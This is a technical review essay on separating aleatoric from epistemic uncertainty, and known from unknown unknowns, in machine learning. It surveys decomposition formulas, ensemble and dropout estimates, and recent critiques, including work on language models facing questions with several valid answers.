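# Separating types of uncertainty in machine learning: aleatoric and epistemic, known and unknown unknowns

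## The open problem and the terms it uses

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how far a user can rely on each of a model's predictions. A model that reads handwriting or medical scans usually outputs a probability for each possible answer. A user can tell from a probability near one half that a prediction is doubtful, but not why. The outcome may be noisy, so that no model could do better, or the model may have had too few examples to learn from. The input may also be of a kind the model's designers didn't plan for, in which case even a probability close to one can be worthless. Researchers try to measure each source of uncertainty separately because they call for different responses.

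From 2019 to 2021, the organisers of a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked for papers on this task, and each year they described it differently. The call for ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2019) invited work on "types of robustness" and on "quantifying different types of uncertainty", which it listed as known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Lakshminarayanan (2020), in the *Call for Papers* for the following year's workshop, kept both types of uncertainty and added contextual anomalies and ambiguities. The topic list for the workshop at ICML (2021) included model uncertainty, data uncertainty and contextual anomalies, but no longer included known unknowns, unknown unknowns or ambiguities.

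Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks and Yixuan (Sharon) Li were organisers in all three years. Justin Gilmer joined them in 2019, Jasper Snoek in 2020 and 2021, and Silvia Chiappa and Sebastian Nowozin in 2021.

The organisers defined none of these terms in the calls and gave no reason for the changes, but the changes affected meaning as well as wording. Model uncertainty and data uncertainty are common names for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which divide uncertainty by its source. Known and unknown unknowns instead divide the world by what a system's model contains. In 2021 the organisers still listed model misspecification and open set learning (learning where an input may belong to a class absent from the training data) as separate topics, but they no longer listed what models leave out as a type of uncertainty to quantify.

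The older phrase returned in July 2026 in the subtitle of a workshop held by a different group at ICML, *The 2nd Workshop on Epistemic Intelligence in Machine Learning*, which was "Learning under Unknown Unknowns for Real-world Impact". The workshop's *Call for Papers* (Muandet, 2026) described epistemic uncertainty as gaps in knowledge that are "unobserved, unmodelled, or fundamentally unknowable". This description combines two things that the earlier vocabulary, read carefully, separates.

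### Definitions

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is about the outcome for one input, before any split into types. The same amount of uncertainty can have different origins, as the example of a die shows.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the outcome. Someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw, even after watching a thousand more. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model. If an unfamiliar die may be loaded, a careful person might still give each face one chance in six before the first throw, but a few hundred throws would improve the forecast. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same contrast between a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may consider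 both answers equally likely in each case, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

Dietterich's published presidential address, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines the other pair. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that the system's model represents, so the system can reason about them, while unknown unknowns are aspects the model does not represent. Suppose the cup holds a marble instead of a die. A model of dice has six outcomes whose probabilities add up to one, which leaves no probability for "rolls off the table". Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin-tossing experiment in which somebody swaps the coin halfway through, or a new rule makes some tosses "invalid". They observe that there is hardly any way to reduce predictive uncertainty if one cannot rule out that something completely unpredictable will happen.

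Two terms from the calls remain. A contextual anomaly is a data point that is abnormal only in its context. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in Antarctica but an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest. The Amazon reading has a low probability given its location, although it falls well within the range of temperatures worldwide. A contextual anomaly is a kind of input, not a kind of uncertainty. Whether it is a known or an unknown unknown depends on whether the model includes location, because a model without that variable cannot tell the two readings apart.

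An ambiguity is an input that fits more than one answer. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) includes the standard example, a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. If every reasonable model would split its probability between the two, the uncertainty is aleatoric, so "ambiguities" in the 2020 list overlaps with "data uncertainty" in the 2021 list.

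### Why the two pairs do not line up

Epistemic uncertainty, as researchers usually compute it, covers known unknowns, as aleatoric uncertainty does, rather than unknown unknowns. To compute it, researchers must first write down a set of candidate models and say how plausible each one is. For the unfamiliar die, each candidate is a set of six probabilities, one per face. Nobody knows which candidate is right, but they are all in the set, so the loading of the die is a known unknown, just as the next throw is. None of the candidates includes the marble, so it contributes to neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty.

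Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. "Approximation uncertainty" is doubt about which candidate model in the chosen class is best, and it shrinks as data accumulate. "Model uncertainty", which they use in a narrower sense than usual, is doubt about whether the class was the right one to choose. They consider model uncertainty very difficult to capture, let alone quantify, and note that most methods assume it away. They find this assumption fairly safe for neural networks, since a large network can fit almost any relation between inputs and outcomes. However, they add the condition that other things must be taken for granted, including a stable source of data and a fixed set of possible outcomes. The marble violates that condition, and a more flexible network would not fix this.

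Muandet's phrase, with its "unmodelled" gaps, therefore covers more than the standard calculation does. Only the narrower sense has an agreed formula.

### The decomposition

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, call the following the most widely used way to split predictive uncertainty:

H(y|x) = E[H(y|x,θ)] + I(y;θ|x)

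Here x is the input, y is the outcome, and θ (theta) stands for the parameters of one candidate model, such as the weights of a neural network. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a fair die about 2.58 bits, and a certain outcome zero. E is an average over the candidate models, weighted by how plausible each one is given the training data.

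The term on the left, H(y|x), is the entropy of the averaged prediction and measures total predictive uncertainty. The aleatoric part, E[H(y|x,θ)], is the average of the entropies of the candidates' individual predictions. The epistemic part, I(y;θ|x), is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is the average amount by which learning one would reduce the entropy of the other.

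*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) justifies these labels by fixing θ. There is then no uncertainty about the model, so the remaining entropy must come from noise. Averaging that entropy over θ gives the aleatoric part, and subtracting this average from the total entropy gives the epistemic part, which is due to not knowing θ. The epistemic part is a mutual information, which is symmetrical, so it also measures how much the true answer for x would reveal about the parameters. If all candidate values of θ give the same prediction, the true answer provides no evidence for one over another, and the epistemic part is zero.

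It is infeasible to average over every possible setting of a large network's weights, so researchers average over a small number of models instead. They either use an ensemble of several networks for the same task or run one network many times with random units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. In both cases, the entropy of the mean prediction is the total uncertainty, the mean of the separate predictions' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

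When the outcome is a number, Depeweg and colleagues offer a counterpart that uses variance in place of entropy:

Var(y|x) = E[Var(y|x,θ)] + Var(E[y|x,θ])

The inner operations apply to the outcome under one fixed candidate, and the outer ones apply across the candidates. The first term on the right is the average noise variance within a candidate (aleatoric), and the second is the variance of the candidates' mean predictions (epistemic). The formula also works for two classes coded as 0 and 1. A candidate that gives probability p to class 1 then has a noise variance of p(1−p). The two versions tend to increase and decrease together. Smith and Gal showed that the variance of the predicted probabilities is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

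### Four cases in bits

Suppose a group of networks classifies handwritten digits as 1s or 7s. Each network outputs a probability that a given image is a 7.

| Image | Probability of a 7 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke that could be either digit | all models: 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A 7 in a style missing from the training data | half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
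| A 7 in a somewhat unusual style | half 0.8, half 0.2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A photograph of a cat | all models: 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first three rows the average prediction is 0.5, so the total is one bit, and a user who saw only the average could not tell the rows apart. The rows differ in the individual models' predictions. An output of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so each model's output in the second row is nearly certain, and almost all of the bit comes from the difference between the models' predictions. In the third row the predictions differ less and each is less certain, so most of the bit counts as noise.

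The proportions depend on the measure used. Measured by variance, the total uncertainty is 0.25 in each of these three rows, and the epistemic part is 0, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. The epistemic share in the third row is therefore 36 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in bits. If one knows nothing about a coin, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the formula gives almost the same result in bits as the third row, 0.72 aleatoric and 0.28 epistemic. Complete ignorance might seem to deserve a higher epistemic score, and results like this contribute to the dispute over the definitions.

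In the fourth row, a digit classifier assigns high confidence to images of cats, a failure that the workshop organisers warned about in all three calls. The answer is wrong, since a cat is neither a 1 nor a 7, yet both parts of the uncertainty are close to zero. The arithmetic is correct, because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal point out, so when the average prediction is 0.99, the epistemic part is at most 0.08 bits. They also cite meaningless images that are far from all training data by any reasonable measure, but that networks still classify confidently.

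The networks might have disagreed about the cat. In theory, uncertainty about the parameters should make predictions diverge far from the training data, and where that happens, a high epistemic term indicates an unfamiliar input. But the formula does not guarantee this divergence. Even a high epistemic term for the cat would reflect disagreement between "1" and "7", and the networks would still assign no probability to "neither".

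### What the split is for

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the source of a system's uncertainty matters a good deal when the system can decline to answer, wait, or collect information first, as many can. They grant that the source may be irrelevant when a system has to answer at once, a point Bayesian statisticians often make against distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

High epistemic uncertainty is a reason to gather more data. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three small artificial problems, choosing which points to label next by either epistemic uncertainty alone or total uncertainty. After 150 rounds, they compared the models by log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better. On a simulated system with complicated noise, the epistemic criterion scored 1.18 and the total scored 0.57. On a problem where the noise varied with the input, the scores were −1.79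 and −1.92. On the remaining problem they were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because epistemic and total uncertainty rose and fell together. The benefit of separating the types of uncertainty therefore depends on noise and ignorance occurring in different places.

When aleatoric uncertainty is high, more images of the same kind will not settle whether the ambiguous stroke is a 1 or a 7. A new kind of measurement, such as a record of the pen's movement, might still help, which is one reason some researchers doubt that "irreducible" is a fixed property. Without one, the user can accept the risk if a mistake would do little harm, or otherwise have the system abstain and pass the case to a person. Abstaining also makes sense for the case in the second row of the table, until somebody has labelled more 7s in the missing style. For language models, Grünefeld and colleagues describe the two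 situations as a question with several valid answers and a question on which the model had too little relevant training data. They say users should distrust the prediction only in the second situation.

Apply the same rules to the cat and they recommend the wrong action. Both numbers are low, so the system answers.

Some researchers hold that two kinds of uncertainty can be defined and measured well enough to act on, a view that Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal advanced for deep learning in 2017. Others hold that two categories are too few, or that existing definitions contradict one another. A third group, whose position is close to Dietterich's, holds that the greater danger is what the model leaves out, however well researchers measure the rest.

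## The case that both kinds can be measured

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, set out to measure both kinds of uncertainty with a single neural network. They worked on two tasks using photographs: estimating each pixel's distance from the camera, and semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel as road, wall, person and so on. They expected more data to reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part.

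Kendall and Gal were motivated partly by safety. In May 2016, an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, which led to the first fatal crash involving such a system. They argued that the crash might have been avoided if the system had been able to assign high uncertainty to that mistake.

### How one network gives two numbers

For the depth task, the network outputs a predicted depth and a variance for each pixel. Nobody has to label the pixels with their true variance, because the network learns it from the loss, the penalty that training minimises:

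½·exp(−s)·(error)² + ½·s

Here s is the natural logarithm of the variance, so exp(−s) is one divided by the variance. If the error is 2 and the variance is 1, the loss is 2.0. If the variance is 4, the first term falls to 0.5 and the second rises to 0.69, for a loss of about 1.19. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so a network that is repeatedly off by about 2 on some kind of pixel learns to output a variance near 4 there. Those pixels then have less influence on the rest of training. Predicting high variance everywhere would increase the loss where errors are small. For an error of 0.5, the loss is 0.72 with a variance of 4 and only 0.125 with a variance of 1. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used the absolute error instead of the squared error, which involves the same trade-off.

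The epistemic estimate is the variance of the depths predicted in 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout per image. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the 50 predicted variances, as in the variance formula of the previous section. For segmentation, the network instead predicts how much noise to add to its class scores before it converts them to probabilities. The aleatoric estimate adds almost no computing time, whereas 50 dropout runs can make some networks 50 times slower.

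### The results of 2017

To test whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure what their names suggest, Kendall and Gal varied the amount of training data and then changed the test data. They used Make3D (photographs with laser-scanned depths), CamVid (street scenes) and NYUv2, whose indoor scenes are unfamiliar to a network trained on either of the others.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
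|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | a quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth | all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation | a quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 0.00196 |
| Segmentation | half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 0.00166 |
| Segmentation | all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 0.00136 |
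| Segmentation | all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 0.0118 |

The depth results fit the theory well. With four times as much data, the epistemic estimate fell by almost two thirds while the aleatoric estimate stayed near 0.5, and only the epistemic estimate rose on the unfamiliar indoor scenes. But the network trained on all the data gave a lower epistemic estimate on unfamiliar scenes (4.87) than the network trained on a quarter of the data gave on familiar ones (7.73). So a threshold for "unfamiliar" that suits one network may not suit another.

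The segmentation results fit less well. Kendall and Gal wrote that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set, but here the estimate more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Indoor scenes might be inherently noisier, so the rise doesn't prove that the aleatoric estimate included epistemic uncertainty. Still, a user could not have relied on the aleatoric estimate to stay constant. The epistemic estimate rose much more, almost ninefold.

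They also noticed that a network modelling only aleatoric uncertainty ranked pixels by reliability much like one modelling only epistemic uncertainty. They suggested that each estimate compensates for the absence of the other where possible. This result doesn't show how much the two estimates differ when one network produces both.

### Whether the two estimates vary separately

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. For each method, they ranked test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, once by the aleatoric estimate and once by the epistemic one. The rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs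 in ten classes, it was 0.93 or more for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks have less data to learn from on the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human annotators with the models' epistemic estimates. They estimated the unavoidable part at 0.45 at most and attributed the rest to the formulas.

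Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to this use of correlation. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 images. Treating the spread of those labels as the truth, they calculated the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which is the aleatoric part, and a given model's excess loss, which they call the regret and take as the true epistemic part. On CIFAR-10H, the two true parts have a correlation of 0.87 because models err mostly on ambiguous images, so perfect estimates of them would be just as correlated.

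The objection largely undermines the CIFAR-10 result. It is weaker for a suite of eight other image datasets, where the true correlation was at most 0.62. Whether it holds for ImageNet is unclear, because the figure of 0.45 is based on the models' own epistemic estimates, and using the regret instead might give a higher one.

### Model bias counted as noise

It is harder to defend the way the loss function counts a network's own errors as noise. Suppose the predicted depth is wrong by 2 throughout a region where the measurements contain no noise. The loss is still lowest at a variance of 4. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, ICML 2026) gives the general rule, taken from earlier work, that the variance a network learns is, on average, the true noise variance plus the squared error of its predicted mean.

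Model bias is systematic error that arises because the model class or training method cannot capture the true function. By this rule, it goes into the aleatoric estimate. Large networks can represent almost any function, but the techniques developers use to keep them from fitting noise, such as early stopping and weight decay, can also smooth away real detail.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. The ten networks in their ensemble all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way. The ensemble gave a high aleatoric and a low epistemic estimate on the left, although the error there came from a lack of knowledge. Someone following the usual rules would have stopped collecting data in the region where the model was wrong.

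An ensemble also misses part of the variation it is meant to measure. Its members share one training set and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, so their disagreement does not include the variation that would come from a different training set. To measure the total variation, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. With 100 training points per dataset, the predictions of these 200 networks had a variance of 0.041, while the epistemic estimates were 0.007 from the ensemble and 0.009 from Monte Carlo dropout. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013, 0.004 and 0.008.

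They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. That suits ensembles and dropout, whose estimates were too low, but three other Bayesian methods in the same experiment overestimated the uncertainty. With 100 points, their estimates were 0.079, 2.1 and 4.2, compared with a reference value of 0.041.

The bias result also changes how one should read the 2017 depth experiment. A falling epistemic estimate shows that the network's predictions vary less from run to run, but those predictions can still be wrong.

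### Why epistemic estimates shrink in larger models

Ensemble members also agree more when the networks are larger. Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and made the networks up to 128 times wider. The mean epistemic estimate on new digits fell from 0.040 to 0.010, while accuracy rose only from 98.0 to 98.5 per cent. On pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen, the estimate fell from 0.228 to 0.110. This second fall is unlikely to reflect a gain in knowledge, because widening a digit classifier gives it no information about clothing.

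The ranking of inputs did not get worse. The chance that a picture of clothing received a higher epistemic score than a digit rose slightly, from 82.4 to 84.8 per cent. The damage in this experiment was to the scale of the scores, which matters to anyone who has set a fixed threshold.

Kirsch suggests that the cause may be a wide network averaging over its many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members. An average over many networks varies less than a single network does, and Kirsch proves that if each member of an ensemble is itself a large ensemble, the members hardly disagree. To test the hypothesis, Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network by masking some of its weights. Compared with ten complete networks of the same width, the sub-networks had a higher mean epistemic estimate on digits (0.015 against 0.010) but a lower one on clothing (0.086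 against 0.114). The evidence is therefore mixed, and Kirsch grants that other mechanisms may be at work.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) showed that one such mechanism is arithmetical, because a finite ensemble cannot produce every pair of aleatoric and epistemic values. Suppose five networks classify a digit as a 1 or a 7, and their average probability for a 7 is 0.02, which gives a total uncertainty of 0.14 bits. They disagree most when four are certain of a 1 and the fifth gives the 7 a probability of 0.1, and even then only about a third of the total is epistemic. With fifty networks, one could be certain of a 7 and the other 49 certain of a 1. The average would be the same, but all of the uncertainty would be epistemic.

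Some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values are impossible, but only where the aleatoric value is below 1/N bits, where N is the number of ensemble members or dropout runs. Christensen and colleagues proved the exact boundary for two classes and conjecture that it holds for more. Near zero uncertainty, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part, regardless of what the networks have learned. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so more of their outputs fall in this region.

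In tests on image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 per cent in the largest. It rose again with more ensemble members. Part of that rise is a statistical artefact, because small ensembles underestimate disagreement on average. After the researchers corrected for this, the mean epistemic estimate was mostly flat. They regard the boundary as one of several contributors to the shrinkage.

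### Questions with several right answers

The problem is more acute for language models because many questions have more than one good answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Asking which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has one answer, insulin, while asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several, including metformin. The paper defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution of answers, and epistemic uncertainty as how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

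When only one answer is right, a model that spreads its probability over several answers cannot have put much on the right one, so high entropy guarantees a large epistemic error. High mutual information guarantees it too, because mutual information can never exceed entropy. Neither guarantee holds when several answers are right. If a question has two equally good answers and two models are each certain of a different one, the mutual information is one bit, the maximum, but the average of their predictions matches the truth exactly. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that any prediction is perfect for one possible truth and badly wrong for another, so no formula applied to the prediction alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

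They needed true distributions for an empirical test, and took them from how often facts appear in Wikipedia. An ideal model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* would say Elsa 67 per cent of the time and Anna 33 per cent, because the counts were 188 and 91. They tested models of 8 to 14 billion parameters from three families, and scored each uncertainty estimate by how often it correctly ranked two questions by epistemic error, where chance is 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on questions with one answer, but only from 0.49 to 0.67 on two sets of ambiguous questions. The score for mutual information across three models dropped from at least 0.85 on questions with one answer to about 0.5 on one ambiguous set and 0.60 or less on the other.

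The Wikipedia counts are a weak point because it is far from obvious that a well-informed model should name Elsa twice as often as Anna. Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models would approach such frequencies with unlimited data. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. Neither point affects the proof, which applies to a model of any size.

According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), uncertainty scores rise when a question has several right answers, which makes correct answers look doubtful. When a question is underspecified, a model often settles on one reading and answers it consistently, and the scores stay lower than they are for wrong answers. For some models, asking them to state their confidence in words detected the problem better than using probabilities or repeated sampling.

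### Scoring estimates by the decisions they support

An uncertainty estimate that fails as a measurement might still help a user choose what to do. Paplhám and colleagues scored fourteen methods on several such uses, including spotting out-of-distribution inputs and choosing which examples to label next. In another, the regret task, the system declines to answer where it is estimated to do much worse than the best possible predictor.

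The methods ranked differently on different tasks. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking by labelling, and 0.18 or 0.04 with the ranking by out-of-distribution detection, depending on how unfamiliar the inputs were. Random variation doesn't explain these low correlations, because two repetitions of the regret task gave rankings with a correlation of 0.93. On a dataset of faces with many guesses of each person's age, the rankings by regret and out-of-distribution detection agreed better, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47, but the rankings by regret and labelling did not agree at all.

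Even when the researchers chose examples to label by the models' true regret, the results on the suite of eight image datasets were close to those of random choice or worse, although they were better on the faces. The regret describes the current model's error on one input, but the value of a label depends on how it changes the retrained model's predictions on other inputs. An unusual image may have a high regret, yet labelling it may do little to improve the model on more typical images. The success of Depeweg and colleagues in choosing points by mutual information is therefore evidence that the score is useful for labelling, but only weak evidence that it measures the regret.

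### Separation with additional information

The strongest reply from those who want to measure both kinds is to estimate each separately instead of deriving both from one set of predictions. Mucsányi and colleagues found a pair of estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The aleatoric estimate came from an ordinary classifier. The epistemic estimate came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. This estimate was unrelated to disagreement among human annotators. However, the method had an advantage because its developers' procedure includes training on altered images, and in this study those images had the same type and strength of corruption as the test images. Its lead over other methods vanished when the corruption became stronger.

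*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a classifier that predicts whether a question put to a language model is ambiguous. Using the classifier's output improved error prediction across models, datasets and uncertainty scores, which supports the view that the scores alone do not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Predicted ambiguity often worked as well as the true labels, so users may not need to label each new question, though someone must first supply labelled examples.

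*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) instead estimates ambiguity from the possible readings of a question, before the model answers it. Comparing answers can miss a real ambiguity when two readings lead to the same answer, or suggest a false one when two equivalent readings lead to different answers. Working from the readings avoids both errors and takes less computation. This method cannot help with the question about type 2 diabetes, which is clear but has several right answers.

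Repeated human labels are the most direct source of extra information. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of annotators' votes instead of one label per image, regret fell from 59 to 37 per cent of the total expected loss in the median dataset. The correlation between the rankings of images by total loss and by regret also fell, from 0.95 to 0.76. Separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates can only be shown to help where those two rankings differ, and on most current datasets they hardly do. On the two datasets where they clearly did, the best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4 and 9 per cent closer to the ideal trade-off between total loss and regret than its best single estimate.

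## The case that two categories are too few

Researchers disagree about what aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are, so it is unclear what even a perfect estimate of either would measure. The disagreement is older than deep learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, which discusses risk and reliability analysis in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) called an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees none. An engineer who can test a batch of steel would call uncertainty about its strength epistemic, while one who must finish the design before anyone orders the steel could call the same uncertainty aleatory.

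On this view, the label records which uncertainties the modeller means to reduce. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still considered it useful in practice.

### A chatbot that can ask questions

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) applies the argument to chatbots. Suppose a user asks when a shop closes, and the shop has one branch that closes at six and another that closes at eight. The user doesn't say which branch, which leaves the chatbot with one bit of uncertainty. No amount of training would remove it, so it looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which branch the user means, and the reply removes the uncertainty entirely, so it also looks epistemic.

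One can object that the reply changes the input, so the bit belonged to the old input and was irreducible there. Kirchhof and colleagues accept this reading as consistent, but they consider the opposite reading equally good because the chatbot could already ask a question when the first message arrived. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, one could also call the uncertainty epistemic until the chatbot stops asking questions and aleatoric from then on, at least until it finds another question to ask. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues argue more generally in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

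A label can depend on the situation without creating a contradiction. If a developer states which questions the chatbot may ask, each uncertainty in the conversation gets a single label. The definitions conflict more seriously when the situation is fully specified.

### Two opposite hypotheses

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the probability of an outcome for a single input. After training, it has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum of one bit here, because one model assigns the outcome a probability of 1 and the other assigns it 0.

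If epistemic uncertainty means the number of models that remain plausible, it is almost zero, because the learner has ruled out all but two values. Kirchhof and colleagues derive this answer from axioms that Wimmer, Sale and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023). Under those axioms, epistemic uncertainty is greatest when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, as with the unknown coin, which scored only 0.28 bits under the entropy decomposition.

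Both intuitions are reasonable. A detective who has narrowed a hundred suspects to two knows much more than before, but the two remaining theories conflict completely over whom to arrest. A third group of researchers measures epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data, so they could not answer without knowing how much data the learner had seen near this input.

The axioms also conflict here. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, summarise two of them as requiring that uncertainty increase with the spread of the learner's beliefs and be highest when those beliefs are uniform. If spread means variance, it is 0.25 for the two opposite hypotheses and only 0.083 for the uniform beliefs. The opposite hypotheses therefore have higher uncertainty than the uniform beliefs under the first requirement but lower uncertainty under the second.

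### Which side model bias belongs on

Model bias creates a similar conflict over the word "irreducible". Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the correct label is 1 between 2.5 and 7.5 and 0 elsewhere, with no noise. If a model can only fit a straight line to the probability, its best fit is a flat line at 0.5, however much data it receives. Its predictions keep one bit of uncertainty at every input, although a model that could fit a curve would remove nearly all of it.

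Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen class, so they count this part as aleatoric. Anyone who requires epistemic uncertainty to disappear with infinite data must do the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that choosing a more flexible class can also reduce uncertainty, which would make this part epistemic. Jiménez and colleagues also count it as epistemic, which is why they describe bias in the aleatoric estimate as an error. Alamri and colleagues count it as neither, because they regard bias as a comparison with the truth, which cannot be computed from the model's beliefs alone, and not as a part of uncertainty.

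When aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty have to add up to the total, assigning a source of error to one category instead of the other changes both numbers. Two teams could therefore agree about the data, the model and its errors, and still report opposite results.

### A hidden bit that training data cannot reveal

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the most common definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the most common measure of it. The proof uses a small example. The input x and its label are each 0 or 1, and one toss of a fair coin sets a hidden bit, J. At x = 0, each label is a new coin toss, independent of J. At x = 1, the label always equals J. The model must predict the label at x = 1, but all its training data come from x = 0 and so contain no information about J.

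The best prediction gives probability one half to each label, so the total uncertainty is one bit. J determines the label, so the average entropy given J, which is the aleatoric part, is zero. The mutual information between J and the label is therefore one bit. It stays at one bit even after a million training examples at x = 0, because labels there provide no evidence about J. A single label from x = 1 would reduce the mutual information to zero.

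Young then compares two statements that researchers often make together:

- Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information term.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data. In Kendall and Gal's words, it is uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data".

The hidden bit is epistemic under the first statement but not under the second. With only two categories, the second statement therefore makes it aleatoric, although the formula gives an aleatoric part of zero. No classification can satisfy both statements. Giving up the first means accepting "aleatoric" uncertainty that one observation removes, while giving up the second means accepting "epistemic" uncertainty that no amount of training data removes.

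Real training data rarely exclude a region completely, so Young also analysed a version in which a small share of the training data comes from x = 1, where one label in ten is wrong. The mutual information starts at 0.53 bits. Ten observations taken at x = 1 would reduce it to less than 0.01. If only one training example in a million comes from x = 1, the uncertainty eventually vanishes, as the second statement requires, but at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 examples. For a rare kind of input, the exact result is therefore a good guide to what happens with a realistic amount of training data.

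### More data or different data

Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which ways of collecting data are permitted, a set the paper calls an acquisition class. This gives three categories. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if one knew J. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source, and mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. The hidden bit belongs to the last category. Young argues that users who see only a single epistemic number cannot tell from it whether to collect more data or different data.

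Physicists already separate these two situations by calling an uncertainty statistical if it shrinks as the sample grows, and systematic otherwise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns readers not to equate systematic with epistemic or statistical with aleatoric, because the two pairs divide uncertainties differently. Better modelling or theory, not just more data, can reduce epistemic uncertainty, so an uncertainty can be both systematic and epistemic, as Young's hidden bit would be.

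New data can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, J and the label are separate coin tosses, so knowing J doesn't help predict the label, and the whole bit of uncertainty about the label is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether the two tosses differ. This report alone doesn't make the label easier to guess, but anyone who also learned J could work it out. The mutual information between J and the label has risen from zero to one bit, and the aleatoric part has fallen to zero.

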